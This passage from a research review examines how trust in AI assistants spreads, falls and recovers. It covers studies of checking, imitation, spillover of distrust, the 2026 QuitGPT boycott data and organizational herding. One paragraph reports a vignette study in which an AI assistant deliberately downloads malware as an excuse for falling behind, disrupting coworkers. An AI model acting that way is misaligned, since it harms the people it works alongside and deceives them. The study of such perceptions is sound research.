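But each user would prefer to leave the checking to others. When the product is safe, checking only reduces the 4 points a user would otherwise get. So a group where every creator is safe and every user keeps checking is never stable. Checking only occasionally helps because it uses fewer points. Over the ten rounds, a user who relaxes after three safe rounds loses less than half as many points to checking as one who never relaxes.

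Bashir and colleagues simulated very large populations in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When users lost few points by checking, creators kept making safe products. When a check took away 0.5 points, an eighth of the benefit of a safe product, the population went through cycles in which users checked less, creators switched to unsafe products, users became careful again, and creators returned to safe products. When a check took away 1 point, most users stopped checking, creators switched to unsafe products, and users then abandoned them.

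In this model, over-reliance does lead to abandonment, because the product gets worse when people don't check. But its time steps are abstract, so we can't use it to predict whether people would leave within days or over several years.

Strong penalties can replace checking. If the fine is larger than the cost of safety, creators keep the product safe even when no user checks, and everyone can keep using it. If the fine is smaller, users may all keep using an unsafe product that is still slightly better than nothing, but abandon one that harms them.

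Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations in which users and creators learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Creators stayed mostly safe when users lost 1 point for each check, but not when they lost 2. Users occasionally tried other strategies, so some of them were checking at any given time. Imitation can remove this protection by leading everyone to adopt the same successful strategy.

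Each creator in this game is either always safe or always unsafe. None acts safely for three rounds and then becomes unsafe once users check less, so the model probably understates the risk of checking only occasionally. AI systems can also get worse for reasons that have little to do with incentives. For example, an assistant may keep applying a clause that the insurer has withdrawn.

The game also gives a reason to doubt that making verification visible would lead to more of it. In Biswas's simulation, seeing colleagues check encourages a person to do the same, whereas in the game, other people's checking reduces the need for one's own. A handler who sees that a colleague has looked up a clause might feel she should too, or might reasonably decide she doesn't need to.

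### Do people copy one another's use of AI?

Several experiments suggest that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends on what others do. Judek (2023), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, paid 254 people according to the accuracy of ten share price forecasts, which could be their own or an algorithm's. Everyone learned how accurate the algorithm had been, but some read that about 36% of earlier participants had used it and others read that about 71% had. Of the people who saw the low figure, 52% chose the algorithm, compared with 65% of those who saw the high one (*p* = 0.030).

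Following the crowd was a good idea in this case, because the algorithm's forecasts were off by about 9% on average, compared with about 19% for people who used their own. The experiment had no control group without a figure, so the high figure may have encouraged people, the low one may have put them off, or both. People may also have treated earlier choices as evidence about the algorithm, even though they knew its past accuracy.

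In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people solved mazes and could pay for help from an imperfect algorithm. According to *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), learning that others used the algorithm increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy did.

Kornowicz and colleagues studied regret as a possible motive for copying others. They asked people in the UK to imagine being new at a consulting firm and needing help with a report. In some versions of the story, the newcomer sees that colleagues, or a manager, usually ask an AI tool for help. In others, they usually ask a senior analyst. The newcomer either follows this example or asks the other source, and the client dislikes the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice.

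Participants reported more regret when the newcomer had gone against the usual practice. They also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, but this difference was smaller when using AI was normal. Whether the example came from colleagues or a manager made no significant difference. A person may therefore copy others to avoid regret if things go wrong, even without believing that the others know best. However, participants only imagined the failure and did not make the choice themselves.

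*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined which of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers started using Copilot CLI, an AI agent that writes and runs code, between January and April 2026. It compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division of the company.

Engineers were much more likely to try the agent if people around them had used it in the previous two weeks. The odds were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues who shared their manager's manager had used it than when none had. That would raise a 5% chance of trying it in a given week to about 14%. The odds were 82% higher when an engineer's own manager had used it. Engineers with more users around them were also more likely to keep using it during their first two weeks.

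Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate influence from similarity, since engineers who work together often have similar tasks and interests.

All four studies concern the choice to use AI or attitudes toward it, whereas Biswas's result depends on whether people verify the AI's answers. An engineer who copies a colleague's use of a coding agent may still read every line it writes. Biswas proposes a more direct test, in which researchers vary whether users can see others using AI with or without checking its answers, then measure how often those users check answers themselves.

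## Does one AI's failure turn people against other AI systems?

News of the withdrawn flood clause could reach a second insurer, whose claims handlers use a different company's assistant. If they then trust their own assistant less, the change is called spillover. Spillover could make one product's failure a common cause of lost trust among the users of every product. People who lose trust in one assistant can switch to another, unless they have come to doubt AI in general. In that case, they may stop using AI at the same time as people whose own system has never failed.

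Distrust can also spread from one task to another within the same product. The forty handlers stopped using their assistant for burst pipes after it made an error about floods.

### From one task to the next

Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, write that when a car's adaptive cruise control fails, the driver might lose trust only in the cruise control (component-specific trust) or also in the car's other automated features (system-wide trust).

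In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice found that people with one perfectly reliable aid and one unreliable aid tended to treat the two as a unit. In a related experiment, reported in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, they had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other, but people again didn't seem to judge the aids separately. Flying may have left them little attention for tracking each aid's reliability.

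Dhuliawala and colleagues found that distrust spread only partly in a version of their betting game that mixed trivia with mathematics. The simulated AI gave confidently wrong answers to only one type of question. Bets on that type then fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, although the AI was as good at those questions as before. The game labeled each question by type, so distrust may spread further in ordinary use, where tasks are harder to tell apart.

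In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied 240 people as they did three tasks with one simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar errors, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Participants did ten problems of each kind, in varying order. For each problem, they chose to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

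People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could be due to optimists giving high estimates throughout. But when the researchers left these earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimates, so experience seems to have mattered too. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate.

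Suppose a handler thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time on every kind of claim, and the error lowers her estimate for floods to 60%. At the rate in this experiment, her estimate for burst pipes would fall by 9 to 12 points, to about 80%. She would still have good reason to use the assistant for burst pipe claims if she gets 70% of them right alone, but she would now stop if she gets 85% right. Her estimate should fall less if she has used the assistant on burst pipes for months, because the experiment measured people's expectations before they had seen the AI attempt a task.

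### From one AI to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments, with 3,724 people in total, on reactions to failures in public services such as the calculation of benefits. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

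The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of about the same size when they gave similar stories to a sample that matched the US population and to people with a background in technology. They call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalize an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than a person's failure to other people.

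Their explanation is that people think algorithms are all much alike. In one experiment, 502 participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge did not significantly affect the gap.

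An experiment with 403 people tested the explanation more directly by telling some participants that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 for a person. In another experiment, the gap also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision. That result is weaker evidence, because participants may have expected the person to catch some of the algorithm's mistakes.

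Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the ratings don't measure how much the failure changed anyone's opinion. A similar gap would have appeared if participants already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than humans. Longoni and colleagues reduced this problem in some experiments by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. A general dislike of algorithms also wouldn't easily explain why information about contractors closed the gap.

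Transference was stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology. In an experiment with 400 people, the gap in transference between algorithms and humans was statistically significant only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort. If the same is true of AI users, a rival's failure would mostly affect people who were already uneasy.

How people describe a failure may also affect trust in other AI systems. When 299 people read about errors in unemployment benefits, they rated another algorithm as more likely to fail after an algorithm's error (5.14) than another brand after a brand's error (4.21). A headline that blames a particular vendor may do less harm to its rivals than one that blames AI. But participants thought people had made most of the brand's decisions, so it isn't clear how they would react to a brand known for its AI.

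In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied deliberate wrongdoing rather than error. Participants read about a human or AI assistant at work. Some read that the assistant deliberately downloaded malware as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' work. For comparison, others read that it followed the normal procedure for downloading software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

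In the first study, with 720 people, the misconduct raised the average rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases were not significantly different statistically. In the second study, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and rated AIs and humans in general. An AI's misconduct raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while a human's misconduct barely changed the rating of humans (4.05 to 4.15).

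People may have good reason for what Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. Most adults have known hundreds of other people, so one more bad example should hardly change their view of humanity. Someone with little experience of AI has more to learn from a single case. Even after the AI's misconduct, the average rating of AIs was still below that of humans. The first study is fairer because it compares two kinds of assistant, and it found no clear double standard.

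It is also uncertain whether an ordinary mistake, such as an out-of-date clause, would spread distrust in the same way as sabotage, since it suggests poor maintenance rather than bad intentions.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found, according to Biswas and colleagues, that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad experience with one algorithm weakens people's belief that humans and AI can work well together. Willingness to use an algorithm is closer to reliance than a moral judgment is, but it does not measure actual use.

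When people lose trust in someone who works with an AI, they may not lose trust in the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who had AI support. When the technician failed, they trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not fall detectably. Similarly, office workers who blame a colleague for misusing an AI assistant may keep trusting the assistant.

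### When is it reasonable to generalize?

Suppose a handler thinks that each of two assistants has a 20% chance of being unsound, meaning that it has a serious hidden fault. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that they share one state, so that either both are sound or both are unsound. This could be because they run on the same model. Otherwise, they are independent. If she learns that the first assistant is unsound, the chance that the second is unsound too becomes

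0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

She should now expect the second assistant to be unsound, even though she hasn't seen it do anything wrong. If the two assistants share nothing, the chance that the second is unsound stays at 20%. Even a 10% chance that they share one state raises that figure to 28%.

The participants who read about separate contractors were therefore right to worry less about the second algorithm. Longoni and colleagues suggest that transference between government agencies may be unwarranted, because agencies develop their own systems or hire different contractors. But those contractors may build on the same language model, and even different models often make the same mistakes.

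Knowing what caused an error is more useful for predicting where it will happen again than knowing that an AI made it. If the vendor's software kept an old copy of the flood clause, every office that uses the software may be affected. If the insurer forgot to remove the clause from its own files, a rival assistant that reads those files would make the same mistake, while the original assistant might work well at another insurer. If the underlying model overlooked a notice withdrawing the clause, other products built on that model could also overlook such notices.

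The same reasoning should apply to good news. If the handler learns that the first assistant is sound, the chance that the second is unsound falls from 20% to 6%. But a single error is usually much stronger evidence than a single correct answer, so even people who reason well may lose trust in other systems faster than they gain it.

Biswas and colleagues consider people rational only if they carry nothing over between unrelated tasks. This seems too strict when one assistant does all three tasks, because a user who doesn't know how it works can reasonably suspect that a fault in one will affect the others. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this inference can be wrong if a product uses separate specialized models for different tasks. Users often can't tell whether it does.

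People can also misjudge how much a particular failure reveals. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people treat an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence about its overall performance. This inference makes sense for a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. But an AI can fail at something easy for humans and still be good at much harder work, so people may reject a useful system. An earlier abstract of the same research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), describes a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice, in which some answers affected users' judgments more than others that were equally uninformative. The evidence is mixed, because Anthis and colleagues' bidding experiment found little difference between the effects of errors on easy and hard tasks.

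### Would people stop using an AI because another one failed?

Much of this evidence consists of ratings of hypothetical cases, and no experiment here followed people who abandoned an AI they depended on because a different one had failed. Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would apply for disability benefits if they needed them, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). Both groups leaned toward applying, but people who had read about an algorithm's failure and imagined their state using an algorithm to calculate the benefits averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for those who had read about a person's failure and imagined a person doing the calculation.

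Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps for family benefits and consumer protection. Across the three services, the expectation of errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of the gap. The rest may exist because people dislike having an algorithm decide, which they could have felt without reading about any failure.

Applying for benefits is also very different from using an assistant at work. Applicants can't choose who calculates their benefits, and they lose money if they don't apply. A handler can often work without the assistant, but may then miss a target.

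The experiments with real choices have other limits. Players in the betting game risked money but couldn't stop using the AI. Biswas and colleagues' participants could work alone, but they had only ten problems per task. Neither experiment tested whether distrust caused by the failure of another company's AI lasts into the following week, when a handler may see her own assistant answer another 25 questions without an obvious mistake.

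Even lasting distrust might not cause many people to stop using AI. It changes the decisions only of people who were already close to working without it, so the same loss of trust could end AI use in one office and have no noticeable effect in another. Some users may instead check more answers, which would be an improvement in an office that had stopped checking.

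## Have large numbers of users ever left an AI service at once?

In late February 2026, many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app within a few days of one another. They objected to an agreement between its maker, OpenAI, and the US Department of Defense, not to the app's answers. Market research firms estimate daily how many people download, open and delete popular apps, so there is a detailed record of the episode, but it is easy to misread.

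### How the boycott unfolded

A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to leave ChatGPT since early February. According to The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?*, the activists objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US immigration authorities screening résumés with a tool built on OpenAI's technology. They recommended other chatbots, including Gemini and Claude.

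On Friday, February 27, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). A Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, and QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers. Some users posted guides to moving from ChatGPT to Claude (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

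Claude ranked 124th among iPhone apps in the US on January 28. It had already climbed a long way in February, after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and it reached first place on February 28. By Monday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. On Tuesday, QuitGPT supporters protested outside OpenAI's headquarters.

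The most widely repeated figures come from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these estimates of the change from one day to the next in the US:

| | Fri., Feb. 27 | Sat., Feb. 28 | Sun., Mar. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% | not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
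| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | not given | +775% | +100% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

### What the percentages mean

A rise of 295% means that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. It doesn't measure the share of users who left, although The News International reported it as an uninstall rate. If the app had 50 million US users and 20,000 of them deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring deletions to 79,000, or about 0.16% of users. Lee doesn't give the real numbers.

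Lee contrasts the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. Uninstalls can't have been growing by 9% a day, because they would have increased thirteenfold in a month. An average of daily percentage changes overstates growth whenever the numbers go up and down. For example, if uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150, they rise by 50% one day and fall by 33% the next, so the average change is about +8% even though there is no overall growth.

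A more useful estimate from Lee is that uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged 200% above their level in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number. People therefore deleted the app about as many times in those four days as they normally would in twelve.

Saturday's 775% rise in one-star reviews looks large because it started from a small base. Lee reports more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, March 2, a rise of 480% in a day. Working backward through the daily changes gives roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. Saturday's rise was therefore only about 400 reviews, and most of the one-star reviews came on Monday.

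The fall in daily users was also smaller than it looks. Lee puts ChatGPT's US daily users only 2% below the previous week's level. The two weekend declines add up to about 17%, but many people probably use ChatGPT less at weekends anyway. On Monday, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose by 3% and Claude's by 10%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so it added about 18 times as many daily users as Claude that day.

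These figures are all estimates from outside the companies, and the firms that produce them sometimes disagree on whether a number rose or fell. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's downloads fell on March 1, both in the US and worldwide. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites Similarweb's estimate that they rose by almost 4% to 312,210, while Claude's rose by 69% to 185,510. Both firms found that Claude's downloads surged, so that finding is more reliable.

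QuitGPT's own totals are weaker evidence of departures. The campaign claimed 700,000 participants, then 1.2 million, then 1.5 million in early March. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, explains that a person could count toward the 1.5 million by canceling a subscription, sharing a boycott message or signing up on the campaign's website. Days later, NDTV's *Over 2.5 million users boycott ChatGPT* reported the campaign's new total as people who had "left," though the estimate relied partly on signatures and social media shares. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users.

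### Did the users stay away?

Uninstalls remained high into April. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts their weekly peak at roughly 200% above average, in the week of March 9–15. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, and ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a much smaller margin than before. Sensor Tower data cited by Futurism show that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April.

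Part of that rise came from ChatGPT having more users. Business Standard's *ChatGPT becomes fastest app to cross 1 billion monthly active users* reports that the app's monthly users had grown by 62% in a year. Adjusted for this growth, uninstalls per user were about three times as high in March as a year earlier, but only about 1.4 times as high in April. The adjustment is rough because the growth figure is worldwide and covers the second quarter.

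ChatGPT kept growing overall. Its monthly users across 25 countries rose from 1.05 billion in December 2025 to 1.11 billion in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. In December 2026, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users. But these totals could hide losses in the US, where the deal caused the most anger. India alone accounted for 33 million of the 60 million monthly users ChatGPT gained between December 2025 and May 2026.

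ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, the same month it would have done so at its 2025 rate of decline, without the boycott. The share had dropped from 65.3% to 52.8% during 2025, or about one percentage point a month. At that pace it would have reached 47.6% in May. The actual figure was 46.4%, so the boycott and everything else that changed in the spring took the share only about a point below the earlier trend.

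An assistant's share can also fall without anyone leaving it. Sensor Tower counts the unique users of each assistant, and the published shares match each assistant's users divided by the total for all assistants. Someone who uses two assistants therefore counts twice in that total. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 30 of them also start using Claude, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 77%.

Many people do use several assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June, about three months after the boycott. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 34% had used Claude. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Claude for 7%, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. (Zou works for Profound, a company, and the survey has no earlier wave to compare with.)

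The most direct evidence on retention is about Americans who already used ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first three months of 2026. Business Standard reports that a month later they were spending 5% less time on ChatGPT than they had averaged over the previous eight months. If the 5% figure includes people who quit completely, few can have quit unless the others began using ChatGPT more. The group also includes people who installed Claude in January, before the boycott, so those who installed it in protest may have cut back more.

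ChatGPT's churn rate, the share of users who stop using it in a given period, rose from 12.7% in January to 14.5% in April. ChatGPT also began showing advertisements in the United States during those months, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to the Pentagon deal. There is little academic research on the boycott. The closest study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), concerns a different movement, Keep4o, whose members wanted OpenAI to keep offering an AI model.

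### Leaving a company without leaving AI

Most of the visible movement was from one chatbot to another. The campaign recommended rival chatbots, and users shared instructions for moving to one of them. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes an appeal telling readers that switching takes ten seconds and costs essentially nothing. Some people may have given up AI altogether, but app data can't identify them.

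People also left over the company's conduct, so they could still think ChatGPT's answers were as accurate as ever. During the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but this gave users no new reason to doubt ChatGPT's help with everyday tasks such as spreadsheets.

The boycott is therefore poor evidence of how users would react if an AI failed badly. It may overstate how easily they would abandon AI, because people who switch to another chatbot still have an assistant, whereas the insurance handlers who went back to reading policies took on hours of extra work. It could also understate the reaction, because a serious fault would affect even the users who don't care about a military contract.

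### News, a campaign or imitation?

That weekend, millions of people could read the same news, a campaign was already asking them to leave, and they could see others leaving. Any of these could have caused a surge in uninstalls.

Different causes can produce the same pattern of departures. Suppose 1,000 people delete an app on Saturday, 500 on Sunday, 250 on Monday and so on, until about 2,000 have left. News coverage may have halved each day, along with the number of people it persuaded. A campaign may have contacted half as many people each day as the day before. Or the news may have persuaded only the first 1,000, after which every two people who left led one more to leave the next day. If nobody had been able to see anyone else leave, the total would still have been about 2,000 in the first two cases, but only 1,000 in the third.

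Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in a 1993 paper. In a simple version of his model, each person's chance of leaving is *a* + *bm*. Here *m* is the share of the group that leaves, *b* is the strength of imitation, and *a* covers everything else, such as the news. Since *m* is also the average of everyone's chances, *m* = *a* + *bm*, and so

*m* = *a* / (1 − *b*).

If 2% of the group leaves, *a* could be 2% with no imitation, 1% with *b* at 0.5, or 0.2% with *b* at 0.9. An observer who knows only that 2% left cannot tell which is correct.

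Comparing groups doesn't necessarily show whether users influenced one another. Manski pointed out that people in a group may behave alike because they respond to one another's behavior, because the group's other characteristics affect them, or because they are similar people in similar circumstances. Someone whose friends all deleted ChatGPT may have copied them, but she may also have deleted it because her politically active friends often talk about the military, or because she read the same article they did.

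The timing offers only weak clues about why users left. A single burst of news should have had its greatest effect immediately, but weekly uninstalls peaked more than a week after the deal, and one-star reviews jumped most on the third day. Imitation could explain the delay, but so could continuing coverage, the protest outside OpenAI's offices, or the arrival of ads.

Claude's place at the top of the App Store is just as hard to interpret. It resulted from people's choices, but it also made news and showed everyone who opened the store what others were choosing. Some people may have taken the ranking as evidence that Claude was good, as in an information cascade. On Monday, Claude was first in Apple's store but only fifth in Google's, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If rankings influence people, iPhone owners should then have installed Claude more often than Android owners who had read the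 same news. But that difference could also arise because iPhone owners were keener on Claude to begin with, which may be why it ranked higher in Apple's store.

### What would separate the explanations?

Records of individual users would help if they included what each person had seen. OpenAI knows when an account closed, but not whether its owner had just read an article, received a message from QuitGPT or seen a friend's screenshot. Social networks know more about what people saw, but a person's feed reflects interests that may also affect the decision to leave. The best evidence would come from cases where exposure was random, such as an experiment in which a social network randomly varied the posts it showed people.

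A music experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, published in 2006, is a good model. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to a group that couldn't see other people's choices, and the rest to one of eight "worlds," where they could see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

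Every world had the same songs and the same kinds of people, so neither could explain differences between the worlds. When visitors could see download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so. The most popular songs also varied from one world to another. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

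Researchers could study departures from an AI service in the same way. Suppose they randomly divide 20,000 willing users into 20 groups and show everyone the same article about the company. Ten groups see a running count of how many of their members have left, and the other ten see no count. If people ignore one another, about the same number should leave each group, apart from chance. If they copy one another, the number of departures should vary more among the groups that see a count than among those that don't, because early departures would encourage other members to leave and a lack of them would discourage it.

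The spread between groups matters because the average could mislead. A count showing that 20 of 1,000 members have left might persuade people to stay, since it also shows that 980 haven't. To measure a campaign's effect, the researchers could send its messages to half of the groups in each set. They would also need to ask participants how good they think the rival product is, to learn whether the count had changed that opinion or only made leaving feel more normal.

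Nobody can rerun the weekend of the boycott without the Reddit post or the App Store rankings, so even perfect counts of uninstalls would leave the role of imitation uncertain.

### Can use grow while trust falls?

The boycott didn't coincide with a general loss of trust in AI's answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,397 US adults from March 19 to 23, when uninstalls were barely past their peak. In it, 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%.

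People did become more pessimistic about AI's effects. In the same surveys, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. But people can use and trust chatbots while still thinking AI is bad for society. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Confidence in AI-generated information also improved over that period, yet 52% of adults expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, while 14% expected more good.

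Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, found in its 2025 survey that 84% of software developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

AI use can grow even as trust falls, because losing trust only makes people stop using AI if they were already close to working without it. Others may check more of its answers, but surveys of whether people use AI will not detect this change.

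People who use AI more also try it on harder tasks. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on a handler's old tasks and 75% of the time on an equal number of new ones, its overall accuracy falls to 85%. She can reasonably report less trust in its answers overall, even though its accuracy on her old tasks hasn't changed.

Some people have little choice about using AI, because employers can require it and search engines can put AI answers above the links. AP-NORC found that use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%, but some of those people may only have read what appeared on the page. In surveys limited to users, average trust can also fall because skeptics have started using AI. If 20 colleagues with an average trust of 0.5 join 40 users with an average of 0.8, the average falls to 0.7 even though nobody has changed their mind.

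It's hard to tell how much each of these matters, partly because researchers measure use more often than trust. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), for example, draws on questions about use from April, August and November 2025, but only the November survey asked about trust in AI's information. Most polls also survey different people each time, so they can't show whether the same person is using AI more and trusting it less.

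Steady use can also hide a growing risk of abandonment. If a handler gets 70% of questions right alone and thinks the assistant gets 90% right, news that lowers her estimate by ten points won't make her stop using it. If her estimate has already slipped to 75%, the same news lowers it to 65%, which is worse than she does alone. Forty handlers' estimates could slip this way together without changing how often they use the assistant, and the news could then give them all reason to stop on the same day.

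## How do institutions take up and drop AI differently from individuals?

Suppose forty claims handlers each decide whether to use an AI assistant, and each has a 10% chance of losing enough trust in it to stop this month, independently of the others. About four will stop, and the chance that all forty do is practically zero. If the head of claims decides for them and has a 10% chance of canceling the assistant, the expected number who stop is still four, but either all forty stop or nobody does.

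The head of claims also has to consider costs that the handlers can ignore. Suppose the assistant saves £300,000 a year in staff time, the vendor charges £100,000, and the company's lawyers expect its mistakes to cost £250,000 a year in lawsuits. The company loses £50,000 a year, so it should drop the assistant even if every handler's trust in it is well calibrated. But once the company has paid a non-refundable annual fee, it is £50,000 better off using the assistant until the contract ends. News of a fault might then have no visible effect for months. If many companies signed one-year contracts at about the same time, they could also leave at about the same time without copying one another.

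Abandoning an AI system also costs an institution money. *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption* points out that a company's spending on training, files and related systems can easily exceed the price of the technology itself. An institution may therefore keep an AI system that most of its staff distrust, or drop one that they like.

### Why organizations copy one another

A manager may copy other managers because a shared failure does less harm to her career. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who worry about their reputations may imitate others' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Their original argument assumes that able managers tend to receive the same information, while less able managers receive noise.

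Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all get the same tip about whether an AI project will pay off, and such tips are right 80% of the time. The others guess at random and are right half the time. Two managers decide one after the other, and employers, who assume that each used her own judgment, later learn who was right. If both were wrong, employers should put the chance that the second manager is able at 46%, since even able managers sometimes get a bad tip. If only the second was wrong, the chance is 13%. A second manager who was right also looks better if the first was right too (65%) than if the first was wrong (53%).

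With these numbers, the second manager would have to be about 88% sure that the first was wrong for disagreeing to be better for her reputation. If she were 75% sure that a popular AI project would fail, she would still protect her career by approving it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that herding can occur in its model even if able managers don't have correlated information, except in degenerate cases. A manager also looks able if she is proved right, so she has reason to choose the option that looks more likely to succeed given earlier decisions. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd," so that nobody can evaluate them, from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

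Something similar may have happened with generative AI. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), people in the industry spoke in 2024 of companies as "haves" and "have-nots," and senior executives tried to be among the haves. An IT employee at a manufacturer told the researchers that colleagues saw little benefit in top executives' AI plans over a free product like ChatGPT, so they kept slowing the plans down. But the executives may have sincerely expected the plans to pay off, so this isn't clear evidence of reputational herding.

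The same motive could speed up abandonment. While every insurer uses an AI assistant, a manager whose assistant fails can point out that the others use one too. Once most insurers have dropped theirs, she would have to explain why she kept hers.

Organizations may also copy one another because they are unsure what to do. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) calls this mimetic pressure, one of three pressures that make organizations alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organizations that an organization depends on, and normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn similar ideas about good practice.

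In a survey for *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) by Orgvue, which sells organizational planning software, 57% of business leaders said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. A leader who gave that answer may have treated a rival's choice as evidence that AI works, worried about losing customers to the rival, or worried about looking out of date.

Copying competitors can also make a technology less valuable to each adopter. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies including Qwest and WorldCom raced to build fiber-optic networks and ended up with far more capacity than they could sell. *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption* uses this example to argue that herds are fragile when each adopter gains less as others join. An insurer that buys AI to undercut its rivals likewise loses its advantage once they all have it.

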